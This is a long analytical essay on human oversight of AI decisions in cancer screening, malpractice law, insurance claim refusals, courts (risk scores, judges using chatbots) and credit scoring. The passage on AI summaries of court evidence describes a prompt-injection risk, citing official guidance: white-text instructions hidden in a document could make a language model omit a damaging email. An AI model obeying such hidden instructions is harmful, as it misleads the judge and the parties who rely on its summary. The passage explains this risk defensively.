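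A radiologist decided whether to clear or recall each woman, so the trial complied with a rule that a human always makes the final decision. But software determined which women's scans got a second reader. Lång and colleagues cite an estimate that a second reader finds 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women, so removing that reader matters unless the software is good at picking the scans where a second reader would help. The single reader could still refer a difficult scan to a meeting of two radiologists.

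By the trial's main measure, women screened with AI did no worse than the control group, whose scans had nearly twice as many human readings. A rule that counted human decisions would still favour the control group. This suggests that regulators should care less about how many people read each scan than about whether readers give the most attention to the scans that need it. Requiring that a human always decides also leaves open the threshold for a second reading, which can matter as much as the final decision because whoever sets it is rationing expert attention. A screening programme should have to defend that threshold publicly, as it would a decision to close a clinic.

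The results may not apply everywhere. Sixteen radiologists at one Swedish unit did all the reading, and only those with more than two years' experience could read alone. The trial also introduced the triage and the marks together, so it can't show how much each contributed.

Replacing two readers with one can save at most half of a programme's reading. MASAI's 44% saving is close to that limit, and saving much more would mean leaving some scans unread by a person. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Chae, 2026) discusses an analysis of 30,724 past Norwegian examinations, in which AI triage could have cut human reading by about 70% while missing 2.7% of the cancers found at screening. Under that plan, software would make the final decision for many women. MASAI did not test this step directly, because a radiologist read every scan.

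England is about to test a more cautious change in breast cancer screening. The trial will examine whether software can replace the second reader, leaving one radiologist for each scan, according to Yesil's *AI Replaces Second Mammogram Readers in UK Trial* (2026). It will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026).

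### The legal cost of disagreeing with AI

A patient who sues for malpractice generally has to show that the doctor owed a duty of care, breached it and thereby caused an injury. The dispute is usually over whether a reasonably careful doctor would have done the same. Jurors can now also compare the doctor with an AI.

Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment by the psychologist Michael Bernstein and his colleagues. More than 1,300 members of the public acted as jurors in two invented cases in which a radiologist missed a serious condition. In the first, a brain bleed, 56% sided with the patient when no AI was used, 50% when the software also missed the bleed, and 73% when the software flagged it but the radiologist rejected the flag. In the second, a lung cancer, Bettelheim reports that 79% sided with the patient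 when the radiologist disagreed with the software.

Suppose a radiologist considers 100 flags harmless and is right about 98 of them. If she rejects all 100, she spares 98 people further tests but misses two cancers. Those two patients are the only ones likely to sue, and the software's correct flags will be on file. If she recalls all 100 patients, 98 have needless tests, but they are unlikely to sue. The safest way for her to avoid lawsuits is therefore to accept every flag, even though her own judgement is excellent. Bernstein fears more of this "defensive medicine", which is costly and makes patients anxious.

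Jurors were 17 percentage points more likely to side with the patient when the doctor had rejected a correct flag from the software, but only six points less likely when the doctor had made the same mistake as the software. Malpractice law therefore gives doctors a strong reason to accept flags and a much weaker one to accept an all-clear. In screening, this should lead to more recalls, some of which will find cancers.

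Two changes made mock jurors more lenient toward the radiologist, and one was telling them how often the software is wrong. When they learned what share of the software's all-clear results were mistaken, the proportion siding with the patient fell from half to a third in the case where both the radiologist and the software had missed the bleed. Courts should admit such figures. In the Norwegian data, about 94% of scans with the top score showed no cancer, and a juror who knew this would find it less strange that a radiologist had rejected a flag.

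The other change was having the radiologist read the scan both before and after seeing the software's answer. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports that nearly 75% of 282 mock jurors found a breach of duty when the radiologist had read the scan only once, after the software flagged it, compared with 53% when the radiologist had read it twice. The radiologist missed the bleed in both versions. Reading twice may protect doctors more than patients, since Schlicker and colleagues found that judging first did not make physicians more accurate. It also takes more time, and radiologists were hoping AI would save them time.

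AI may also complicate treatment decisions by recommending something other than standard care. In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) asked 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians about a cancer patient harmed after chemotherapy. The doctor gave the standard dose in some versions and a different dose in others, either following or rejecting the software's advice. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether other reasonably careful doctors could have made the same decision.

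| Dose given | AI's advice | US public | German public | German physicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | The same dose | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard | A different dose | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Non-standard | The same dose | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Non-standard | A different dose | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

Among Americans, agreeing with the AI raised a doctor's rating by 0.42 points whichever dose the doctor gave, while giving the standard dose raised it by 0.29. Standard care has traditionally been a doctor's best defence, but participants in all three groups rated a doctor who rejected unusual advice and gave the standard dose about the same as one who followed the advice. Tacconelli and colleagues conclude that malpractice law need not discourage doctors from using AI. That is good news when the advice is sound, but it also means that doctors get little legal credit for resisting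 unsound advice.

Participants in these experiments read short summaries. They didn't hear opposing experts or argue with other jurors, and the differences in the chemotherapy study were all under one point. Real cases are still scarce. In KevinMD's *Why AI has outpaced medical malpractice law* (2026), the head of America's largest physician-owned malpractice insurer says he has seen almost no AI-related lawsuits. He also warns that following AI away from standard care can put a doctor in legal jeopardy, though the chemotherapy study gives some reason to doubt this. But doctors also respond to lawsuits they only fear, and being afraid to reject AI flags could change how they read scans long before any court rules on the matter.

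### Sharing liability among doctor, hospital and provider

Bettelheim cites researchers at Johns Hopkins University who found that the public consistently considered physicians more liable than the companies that sell AI, the health systems that adopt it or its regulators. In a European survey of radiologists that *Radiologist burnout* cites, 41% expected radiologists to bear legal responsibility for harm involving AI, and another 41% favoured sharing it with the manufacturer.

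In November 2026 the AMA called for federal and state laws to shield doctors from liability when AI products harm patients. According to Bettelheim, it also wants AI companies to carry adequate liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance. Disclosure and insurance would help patients with or without the shield. The shield is risky because a doctor who could never be liable for following AI would have even less reason to question it. It would be safer to protect only doctors who can show they examined the case themselves, whether or not they then agreed with the software.

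The Cicero Institute, an American policy group, has proposed a model bill that would go further. Nonalgorithmic's *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026) describes the bill, under which states would license companies to diagnose and treat patients through AI without supervision of each case. A patient who relied on the service would have a provider–patient relationship with the company, so the company would presumably owe the duties that a doctor owes now, and it would be clear whom to sue. But if the state failed to decide on an application within 90 days, the company would automatically receive a provisional license based on its own sworn statement. Earlier versions of the bill failed in Idaho and Iowa, and the American Medical Association opposes licensing AI as a physician.

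A third approach is no-fault compensation, which the WHO has suggested governments consider for harm from medical AI. Sweden already has patient insurance that works roughly like this. A woman whose cancer was missed by a radiologist in the MASAI trial could claim compensation if an experienced specialist would have seen it. Radiologists therefore have much less reason to recall everyone, which may be one reason Sweden was a good place to try single reading. But no one would have a reason to fix the software unless the insurer charged hospitals or providers more when their systems caused more injuries.

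Where negligence law still applies, the fairest way to divide liability would be by how much control each party had. Suppose a radiologist with 90 seconds for each scan clears one on which the software failed to mark a tumour, and the provider knew that its latest update missed tumours of this kind. The provider should bear most of the cost because it didn't warn anyone. The hospital should bear some because it set a pace that left no time for a careful second look. The radiologist should bear a share only if a competent reader could have seen the tumour in the time available. As under the EU's Product Liability Directive, courts could let the patient recover the full amount from any of the three, so that she doesn't have to work out how the software failed before anyone pays her.

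Hospitals and providers can also divide the risk by contract. This lets providers pass on liability, a practice that the UK's Joint Committee on Human Rights criticised. Regulators could stop providers from passing on liability for defects they knew about and did not disclose.

### When an insurer refuses to pay

An insurer's reviewer works under almost the opposite pressure from a treating doctor, who may face a jury for missing a bleed. A doctor who refuses to pay for the scan on the insurer's behalf almost never does. Many Americans get health cover through an employer, and federal employee benefits law generally prevents them from suing the plan for malpractice-style damages, as the Supreme Court confirmed in *Aetna Health v. Davila* (2004). A patient wrongly refused a $10,000 treatment can usually recover little more than the $10,000, even if going without it ruined her health.

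In *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (2023), ProPublica and The Capitol Forum showed how little human review can amount to. Cigna, a large American insurer, used a system called PxDx to flag claims where the company did not accept the procedure for the patient's diagnosis. Company doctors then signed the refusals in batches. Over two months in 2022, they refused more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. Nobody can open a file in 1.2 seconds, so the doctors presumably signed most of the refusals without looking at the patients' cases.

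Cigna disputed the report, describing PxDx as a simple sorting tool that involved no AI. It also said the review took place after treatment, so no one went without care because of it. Patients could still have to pay for the treatment, however. Whether the software counts as AI also makes little difference to them, because the doctor's signature implied a medical judgement that no doctor had made.

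UnitedHealth's nH Predict software estimates how long someone leaving hospital will need a nursing home or rehabilitation, based on records of similar patients. In November 2023 the families of two patients who had died sued UnitedHealth, alleging that it used these estimates to stop paying for care that the patients' doctors said they still needed. STAT, a medical news site, reported that managers had told staff to keep stays within 1% of the predicted length. If so, the employees had no real authority to disagree with the estimates. UnitedHealth says the tool only helps to plan care and does not make coverage decisions.

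The lawsuit alleges that the software has a 90% error rate, but this is the share of appealed refusals that were reversed. It also alleges that about 0.2% of patients appeal. Out of 10,000 refusals, that would mean 20 appeals and 18 reversals, with no information about the other 9,980. People probably appeal when they have a strong case, so the true error rate is likely to be much lower. In 2022, the US health department's inspector general provided a better estimate for private Medicare plans in general, when its reviewers found that 13% of a sample of refused requests for advance authorisation met Medicare's coverage rules. That is still about one wrong refusal in eight, and very few patients appeal.

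In February 2025 a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed most of the claims against UnitedHealth because Medicare law overrides them. He let the claims for breach of contract and breach of good faith go ahead, partly because the plan documents had promised that clinical staff and physicians would make coverage decisions. He did not decide whether the software had replaced these clinicians. The ruling shows that an insurer that promises human decisions in its documents may have to prove that it provided them.

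Regulators have responded by requiring that people make the decision to refuse coverage. In February 2024, Medicare told private plans that they may use an algorithm to help make coverage decisions, but may not end payment based solely on a prediction of how long a patient will need care. The plan must consider the patient's own circumstances, and a professional with relevant expertise must review any refusal made on medical grounds.

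California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, applies a similar rule to insurers the state regulates. Only a licensed physician or another qualified professional, not software, may deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity, and they must first consider the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's history. Any software the insurer uses must not rely only on data about groups, and state officials may inspect it. Arizona, Maryland, Nebraska and Texas have since passed related laws.

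SB 1120 leaves insurers free to automate approvals. This is sensible because a mistaken refusal can harm the patient's health, while a mistaken approval loses the insurer money. It also lets reviewers spend their time on the cases where they are most useful. Signing batches of unread refusals would clearly break the law, since the doctor has to consider the patient's history. But SB 1120 sets no minimum review time and does not require insurers to publish how long reviewers spend or how often they disagree with the software. Without those figures, an outsider would have trouble telling a careful reviewer from one who spends 1.2 seconds on a case. The reporters who exposed PxDx relied on internal company records.

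A qualified reviewer can still have a conflict of interest, as Medicare's WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction) pilot shows. The pilot began in January 2026 in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington, and is due to run for six years. Private technology companies use AI to check requests for services that Medicare considers prone to waste, such as skin substitutes and some knee operations. A licensed clinician must make any decision not to support payment, but the companies earn a share of the spending they prevent. Medicare adjusts their payments for quality, but a clinician who works for one of these companies still knows that refusing a request can earn her employer money. Medicare could weaken the conflict by paying a fixed fee for each review and deducting money for every refusal that an independent doctor overturns.

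## Human decisions in the courts

Unlike an insurer's reviewer, who can save her employer money by refusing a claim, a judge is supposed to gain nothing from ruling either way and has to give the losing side a fair hearing. Courts mainly use two forms of AI, risk scores and language models. Risk scores estimate whether someone will miss court or reoffend, and they inform decisions about bail, sentences and parole. A judge weighs the score alongside the other facts. Language models summarise evidence, research the law and draft rulings, and a judge who relies on a draft may be leaving the weighing to the model.

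### Independence, a hearing and reasons

Judicial independence usually means that a minister can't tell a judge how to rule, but a justice ministry can influence rulings less visibly through software. If it buys a risk tool and chooses the threshold for "high risk", it can shift thousands of bail decisions without contacting a judge. A faulty model also pushes every judge who uses it in the same direction, whereas judges working alone make different mistakes, which appeals and disagreements between courts can expose.

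A hearing serves little purpose unless what the defendant says can change the result. He can correct errors in the data used to calculate a risk score, such as a conviction that belongs to someone else, but the tool can't take into account his argument that his latest arrest matters less than it seems to. A person has to be able to consider that argument after seeing the score.

Judges also have to give their own reasons for their rulings. A correct diagnosis helps a patient even if the radiologist explains it badly, but an appeal court reviews a ruling largely by testing the reasons for it. If a judge publishes reasons that played no part in her decision, the court will test the wrong thing. Supporters of role-reversibility would add that a judge must be someone who could one day stand trial herself.

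### Loomis: considering a score without relying on it

The leading American ruling on risk scores in sentencing is the Supreme Court of Wisconsin's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). Prosecutors believed Eric Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, trying to flee an officer and driving a car without the owner's consent. His pre-sentence report included scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool that rates people from 1 to 10 on three kinds of risk. Loomis was rated high risk on all three.

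The report included a warning that the scores were not meant to determine whether someone went to prison or for how long. The judge still listed them among his reasons for ruling out probation. He imposed sentences totaling six years of confinement and five of supervision.

Loomis argued that he could not challenge the scores' accuracy because Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, kept its formula secret. The court replied that he could check the 21 answers about his record listed in the report and argue that other evidence showed the scores were wrong. This reply is weak because knowing that the tool correctly counted 12 arrests does not tell a defendant how much those arrests should have raised his score.

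Loomis lost, but the court limited how judges may use COMPAS. They may not use the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe a sentence should be. They also may not treat a score as the determining factor in whether an offender can live safely under supervision in the community. The judge must explain which other factors independently support the sentence. Reports must carry written warnings that the formula is secret, that the scores describe groups and not individuals, and that some studies have raised questions about whether they rate minority offenders too high. At the time, nobody had completed a study of whether COMPAS worked on Wisconsin's population.

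Chief Justice Roggensack put the rule more simply in a separate opinion, writing that judges may consider COMPAS but may not rely on it. It is hard to tell the two apart. The trial judge said afterwards that he would have passed the same sentence without the scores, and the court accepted this. He may well have been right, but a judge anchored by a score would probably say the same thing just as sincerely, because people are poor at noticing what influenced them. A court could get better evidence by having judges write down a provisional sentence before they see the score.

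Justice Abrahamson, who also agreed with the result, wanted judges to discuss a tool's strengths and weaknesses on the record. She noted that her court had asked both sides how COMPAS worked and got few answers, and that it had refused Northpointe's request to file a brief. If a state's highest court could not find out how the tool worked, a busy trial judge is unlikely to do so.

The European Union's AI Act bans tools that rely solely on profiling or personality traits to predict whether a person will commit a crime. It allows tools that support a human assessment already based on objective facts linked to criminal activity. A European court could therefore probably use a tool like COMPAS to assess a convicted offender, subject to the Act's duties for high-risk systems once those duties apply.

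### Outcomes that nobody sees

Loomis concerned whether a judge may use a score. Researchers cannot easily tell whether using one improves decisions, because they can see how defendants behave on release only if a judge released them. Statisticians call this the selective-labels problem, and banks face it with the applicants they reject.

Suppose a judge releases 700 of 1,000 defendants. A tool would jail 100 of those 700 and release 100 of the other 300 in their place. According to court records, 40 of the people the tool would have jailed missed court. Nobody knows how many of the people it would have released would have missed court, because the judge jailed them. If 15 would have, using the tool would prevent 25 missed dates. But the judge may have jailed them for reasons missing from the tool's data, such as a threat to leave the country. If 60 would have missed court, using the tool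 would add 20 missed dates.

Researchers can get around the problem by using differences between judges. Suppose lenient judges release 80 of every 100 defendants and strict judges release 70. If the court assigns cases more or less at random, both groups of judges see similar defendants. Researchers can take the 80 whom lenient judges released, count the ten whom a model rates riskiest as jailed, and compare the remaining 70 with the 70 whom strict judges released. Everyone in this comparison was actually released, so their outcomes are known. The method can test only the model's extra detentions, though, because the model never releases anyone whom the lenient judges jailed.

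### What scores do to bail, sentences and parole

In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Jon Kleinberg and colleagues trained a model on arrests in New York City between 2008 and 2013 and studied about 555,000 defendants. New York law at the time required judges to consider only the risk that a defendant would not return to court. Judges released about 74% of defendants, and about 15% of those released missed a court date. Judges also released nearly half of the 1% of defendants whom the model rated riskiest, and 56% of those released missed court.

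In a simulation, the model could cut missed court dates by up to 24.7% while jailing the same number of people, or jail up to 41.9% fewer people with no increase in missed dates. Kleinberg and colleagues also built a model that predicted the judges' decisions, and following its predictions gave better results than what the judges actually decided. This suggests that some of the judges' errors came from inconsistency, such as treating similar defendants differently on different days.

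The New York study shows what a machine might achieve by itself, since no judge used the model. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023), by Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang, examined judges who could override an algorithm's recommendations. It found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of those judges' overrides were no better than random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm on accuracy and fairness. These judges seemed to make better use of information that the algorithm lacked, and to react less strongly to dramatic events.

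That result is a problem for a rule that gives every judge the same power to override. Removing the power would lose the good overrides along with the bad ones. Letting only the best judges keep it would require officials to grade judges on their rulings, which threatens judicial independence. Courts could instead give each judge private figures on how the defendants she released behaved, though she still wouldn't learn how the people she detained would have behaved if released.

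Judges can also override recommendations unequally. In a 2019 study of Kentucky's bail reforms, Alex Albright found that judges were more likely to override a recommendation against cash bail for Black moderate-risk defendants than for white defendants with similar scores.

Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac's *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* examines sentencing in Virginia, which introduced risk scores partly to keep the lowest-risk quarter of prison-bound nonviolent offenders out of prison. Judges gave longer sentences to people with high scores and shorter ones to people with low scores. Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that this reduced reoffending, and judges seemed to use the scores less over time.

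Age was part of the explanation. Young people reoffend more, so the tool rated them as risky, but judges often went easier on them because they considered them less to blame. A researcher who counted only reoffending would record this leniency as a mistake, though many people would consider it just. The Loomis court similarly observed that a score for future crime is a poor guide to how much punishment someone deserves.

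The evidence on parole is somewhat more favourable. Richard Berk (2017) studied Pennsylvania's parole board as it began to use machine-learning forecasts. The overall release rate didn't change, but the board released a different mix of prisoners, and the forecasts appeared to reduce new arrests for both violent and nonviolent crime. Prediction may suit parole better than sentencing because a court has already set the punishment, so the risk of release is a much larger part of the decision.

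### The Dane County trial

In Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers ran a randomised trial in which the case number determined whether the judge saw the Public Safety Assessment. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, by Eli Ben-Michael, Kosuke Imai and colleagues, analyses 1,891 of these cases.

Randomisation solves half of the selective-labels problem. Suppose there are 1,000 defendants in each group, and *N* of them would misbehave if released on a signature bond. Random assignment makes *N* about the same in both groups. If 120 people on signature bonds misbehave when the judge decides alone, and 115 when the judge has the score, then the judge imposed cash bail on *N* − 120 people who would have misbehaved in the first group and *N* − 115 in the second. The score helped the judge identify five more of these people, whatever the value of *N*.

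The trial can give only a range for how well the score would perform alone. If the score alone had decided, some people on whom the judge imposed cash bail would have received signature bonds instead, and nobody knows how they would have behaved.

Ben-Michael, Imai and colleagues found that the score did not improve the accuracy of the judge's decisions, although a trial of this size could have missed a small benefit. Decisions based on the score alone were generally worse than the judge's, whether or not the judge had seen the score. They would have imposed unnecessary cash bail on too many people, and more often on nonwhite defendants than on white ones. A language model also did worse than the judge, but today's models are much more capable than the one studied.

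### Why the studies seem to disagree

A machine beats judges in New York and loses to one in Dane County. The studies did not ask the same thing, however.

| Study | Comparison | Outcome | People whose behaviour on release is unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kleinberg and colleagues | Judges against a model that replaces them | Missed court dates | Estimated from similar people whom judges released, with a check that uses lenient judges |
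| Angelova, Dobbie and Yang | Each judge's overrides against the algorithm | Misconduct before trial | Estimated from differences between judges |
| Stevenson and Doleac | Sentencing with and without scores | Sentences and reoffending | Not a problem, since the study covers everyone sentenced |
| Ben-Michael, Imai and colleagues | A judge alone, a judge with a score, and the score alone | Misconduct before trial | Cancelled out by randomisation for the judge, and given as a range for the score alone |

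The algorithms also differed. Kleinberg and colleagues fitted a flexible model to hundreds of thousands of local cases, while the Public Safety Assessment uses fixed points and was built for use across the country, so equal performance would be surprising. The Dane County table that turns scores into recommendations also reflects local choices about how cautious to be, so a poor result for the score alone may be partly due to the table.

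The main question is what judges know about the people they detain. The largest gains in the New York simulation depend on the assumption that jailed defendants would have behaved much like released defendants with similar records. If judges often detain people for good reasons that never reach the file, the simulation overstates those gains. The test with lenient judges supports the model without this assumption, but only for decisions to jail more people. In Angelova, Dobbie and Yang's study, 10% of judges beat the algorithm, which shows that useful private information exists, but the results for the other 90% show that most judges either lack it or misuse it.

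Together, the studies make it likely that a good local model ranks defendants by risk better than most judges do. They give little reason to expect that giving judges a simple score will change much. Both findings weaken the argument for human oversight of bail on grounds of accuracy. A better defence is that someone has to decide how much risk justifies jail, and has to listen when a defendant explains why his case is unusual.

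### Rules for judges who use language models

*Sentencia T-323 de 2024*, from Colombia's Constitutional Court, is one of the first major rulings on judges' use of chatbots. A mother had sued her autistic son's health insurer over charges for his care and the cost of transport. The appeal judge ruled for the boy, then asked ChatGPT 3.5 questions and copied its answers into the judgment. The Constitutional Court had to decide whether a judge or a machine had ruled on the case.

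The court found no breach of due process, because in the written judgment the judge had set out his position, the constitutional rules, a matching precedent and the solution before he turned to ChatGPT. It also found that he had not been fully transparent or responsible in using the tool. The court set out 12 principles for judges, including human control, verification and "no sustitución de la racionalidad humana" (no replacement of human reasoning), and gave the body that runs the judiciary four months to issue guidance.

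Asking whether a judge decided before consulting a chatbot is sensible, but the order of paragraphs in the judgment is weak evidence of this. A judge could adopt the chatbot's answer and then write the judgment in the approved order. A dated note of the provisional decision, or a log of the judge's questions to the chatbot, would be more convincing.

Under the EU's AI Act, tools that help judges apply the law are high-risk, but purely administrative tools, such as software that removes names from judgments, are not. Recital 61 states that a human must still make the final decision, but recitals guide interpretation and don't impose duties by themselves.

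UNESCO published the final version of its *Guidelines for the use of AI systems in courts and tribunals* (2025) in December 2025. They build on the brief safeguards for judges in paragraph 63 of its Recommendation. According to OlarteMoure's *Unesco sets the global standard for AI use in the judiciary*, a law firm's summary, they contain 15 principles, including human oversight and auditability. The guidelines do not bind any court, but courts needed guidance. In a 2023 survey that UNESCO (2024) described in its consultation draft, 44% of the judges and other court professionals who responded already used AI tools for work, but only 9% said their organisation had offered guidelines or training.

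Judges in England and Wales have more detailed instructions in the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025), under which they are personally responsible for everything produced in their name and must always read the underlying documents. The guidance recommends against using AI for legal analysis because public chatbots "do not produce convincing analysis or reasoning". Models have improved greatly since October 2025, so this reason will not last. A rule that judges must do their own reasoning needs a justification that would still hold if chatbots reasoned well.

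The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, from October 2026, limits AI to supporting judicial decisions, however good the AI is. Scottish Legal News' *England* reports that AI may not determine outcomes or replace a judge's reasoning, assessment of evidence or discretion. Judges may use only approved tools, which a steering group oversees. The lead judge for AI chairs the group, which helps to protect judicial independence. Rose (2026) reports in *Judiciary to take "cautious but positive" approach to AI use* that the responsible judge must review, verify and approve every AI output used in judicial work.

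A US federal courts task force issued interim guidance on AI in July 2025 but did not publish it. FedScoop's *Interim AI guidance for US courts aims for experimentation with guardrails* describes the guidance based on a letter to the Senate. The guidance cautions judges against delegating core functions, such as deciding cases, to AI, recommends that they verify outputs independently, and states that they are accountable for the work. More guidance may follow within a year, according to InternetUA's *Судова система США готує нові правила використання ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian account of a Reuters story from September.

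All these rules require the judge to make the decision, but they differ on whether judges should disclose their use of AI. Colombia's court expects judges to be transparent about it. English judges have no general duty to describe their preparatory work, and American judges are asked only to consider disclosure. Judges need not disclose that they used AI to correct punctuation, but a party does need to know if AI summarised his evidence or drafted the findings against him, because he is the most likely to notice what the AI left out.

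### Two rulings that American judges withdrew

In the summer of 2025, two federal judges issued rulings with serious errors, and that October both admitted that their staff had used AI. According to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Called Out for Nonfactual Rulings Admit to Use of AI* (2025), an intern for Judge Julien Neals in New Jersey had used ChatGPT for research, and the ruling contained invented case quotations. A law clerk for Judge Henry Wingate in Mississippi had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to help draft a ruling that referred to parties and allegations unrelated to the case.

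Both judges had several humans in the loop. The Washington Times (2025) reports that the judges signed the final rulings, but Reuters (2025) reports that neither ruling had gone through the usual review in the judge's chambers. Neals accurately called the release of his draft "human error", and part of that error was that nobody had checked the AI's work.

The judges' remedies differ. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases Judges’ Responses Owning Up to AI Use*, Wingate now requires a second independent review of every draft and a printed copy of every case it cites. Printing the cases guards against invented quotations, whether they come from a chatbot or a clerk. Neals put his ban on AI drafting in writing and added several levels of review. The ban may be hard to enforce, since his intern had already broken an unwritten version.

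Neither remedy does much about subtler errors. Anyone can catch a false quotation by looking it up. It is far harder to notice that a draft has left out the fact that should have decided the dispute when the cases it cites are real and correctly described. The two rulings are therefore evidence that courts sometimes skip basic checks, but they provide little evidence of how often judges sign drafts with less obvious faults.

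Courts have penalised lawyers for citing invented cases, and Senator Chuck Grassley complained that judges did not seem to be held to the same standard. In the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Calls on the Federal Judiciary to Formally Regulate AI Use*, he argues that a judge can't excuse a bad order by blaming an intern, any more than a lawyer can excuse a bad brief by blaming a paralegal. The judges withdrew their rulings and later changed their procedures, which makes them answerable in a real sense, but they explained the errors publicly only after Grassley asked them to.

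### How judges and language models decide the same case

In *Judge AI* (2025), Eric Posner and Shivam Saran gave GPT-4o a war crimes appeal that other researchers had earlier given to American federal judges. The materials varied how sympathetic the defendant was and which side precedent favoured. Precedent affected the model's decisions and sympathy did not, while the opposite was true of the judges.

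Posner and Saran's 2026 follow-up, *Silicon Formalism*, used an earlier experiment in which 61 federal judges decided which state's law applied to a car accident. GPT-5 reached the legally correct result every time, while the judges did so in about half the cases.

This result weakens the argument that human judges are preferable because they follow the law more reliably. It is less clear that the model was the better judge, because some departures from a rule are favouritism, but others are mercy or common sense that the rule failed to provide for. The experiments also had judges and models work separately, so they did not test whether a judge who receives a model's draft would correct its errors or add some of her own.

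### Whose reasons are they?

Judge Brown, the hypothetical judge who signs a language model's drafts without reading them, would break every set of rules described here. Most judges who use AI will fall somewhere between Brown and a judge who writes every word herself, and the rules cover them less fully.

Some uses of AI clearly leave the decision with the judge. Sir Colin Birss, then England's lead judge for AI, finishes a judgment before he uploads it to the judiciary's secure chatbot to look for inconsistencies, according to Law360's *AI Makes My Judgments Better, Justice Birss Says* (2026). He has already formed his own view by then, so he can compare it with any contradiction the chatbot finds. New Law Journal's *Chancellor sets out AI use on the Bench* (2026) reports that English judges also use AI to suggest how to remove names from judgments they have already written.

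AI summaries carry risk because they determine which facts the judge thinks about, although courts often treat them as a safe place to start. The English guidance warns that a party can hide instructions in a document in white text, which a person won't see but a language model may follow. The hidden text could instruct the model to leave out a damaging email. The judge might then write every word of the ruling herself and still decide the case without considering that email.

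Requiring judges to read the underlying documents keeps them from relying on an AI summary alone, but it also removes much of the summary's benefit. A summary saves little time for a judge who reads all 600 pages of evidence, so a judge who saves a day probably hasn't read them. The summary works best as an index that she uses after reading the evidence. Used this way, AI is a modest help but won't clear a backlog.

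The same problem arises at the end of the process, when a model drafts the reasons. If a judge decides the outcome, notes her main reasons and then has a model turn them into prose, the decision is still hers. If the model supplies the reasons as well, she has to test them as she would a law clerk's draft. Deciding first may not make her more accurate, since it didn't help the physicians who listened to heartbeats, but in court it ensures that there is a human decision for the reasons to explain.

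An appeal court could check fairly easily whether the judge or the AI decided a case. It could ask for the judge's dated notes and compare them with the AI's draft and the final ruling. If the notes contain the outcome and the points that decided it, the AI only helped with the writing. If there are no notes and the ruling matches the draft word for word, the appeal court should not presume that a judge weighed the case, and should be willing to order a new hearing.

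## Human decisions in credit

Most people who apply online for a credit card or a small loan never deal with a person. Human involvement usually means that applicants can ask for a review after a refusal. European law has strengthened that right. American law requires lenders to tell applicants why they were refused, but does not require anyone to review the decision.

### From bureau score to cut-off

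Suppose someone applies on a website to borrow €3,000. She enters her income, rent and job. The lender's software checks her identity and requests her file from a credit bureau, a company that collects repayment records from many lenders. The bureau sends back her records and often its own score. The lender's model combines these with what she entered to produce a score, and the software applies any fixed rules, such as refusing anyone with a recent bankruptcy. It then compares her score with the lender's cut-off and sets an interest rate. Staff see her application only if something doesn't fit, such as a payslip that contradicts the form, or if her score is near the cut-off and the lender reviews such cases.

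Cost is the main reason lenders use human underwriters for mortgages but often not for small loans. Suppose a lender earns €60 on a typical small loan, approves one application in three, and pays staff €40 an hour to spend half an hour on each file. Reading every application would cost €60 for each loan made, which is the entire profit. On a €300,000 mortgage, the same half hour costs almost nothing compared with the interest, so the lender can afford a human underwriter.

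A review after refusal costs much less because few people ask for one. But it misses people whom the software approved at too high an interest rate because of a mistake in their file. They have their loan, so they may never learn of the mistake.

### SCHUFA: a score as a decision

A credit bureau can say that it only supplies a score, and a lender can say that it doesn't know how the bureau calculated it. The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) dealt with this problem in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit bureau. A lender had refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in the court papers, after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA to show her the data it held on her and to erase entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It added that its customers made the actual decisions.

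The data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse declined to act against SCHUFA, and OQ went to court in Wiesbaden. That court asked the CJEU whether producing the score was itself an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR. In the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the judges went through the article's three conditions:

1. There must be a decision. The GDPR does not define the word, and the CJEU read it broadly enough to include the calculation of a score.
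2. The decision must rest solely on automated processing. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's scoring was profiling, so the CJEU considered this condition met.
3. The decision must have a legal or similarly significant effect. The Wiesbaden court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases, which was enough.

A bureau therefore makes an automated decision when it produces a score on which a lender "draws strongly". The CJEU wanted to close a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, OQ could not demand an explanation from SCHUFA, and the bank could not give her one because it generally lacks the information.

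The second step has the largest consequences. It applies the word "solely" to the bureau's work, where no person looks at the individual, rather than to the bank's, where someone might. Adding a loan officer at the bank doesn't change how the bureau produced the score, so it helps only if the officer's judgement makes the score less decisive.

Under the ruling, a bureau may still produce credit scores if one of the exceptions in Article 22 applies, such as a national law with suitable safeguards. The CJEU left the Wiesbaden court to decide whether German law met that test. That court had serious doubts, because the German statute regulates the use of scores but not their creation.

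### An officer who follows 98 scores out of 100

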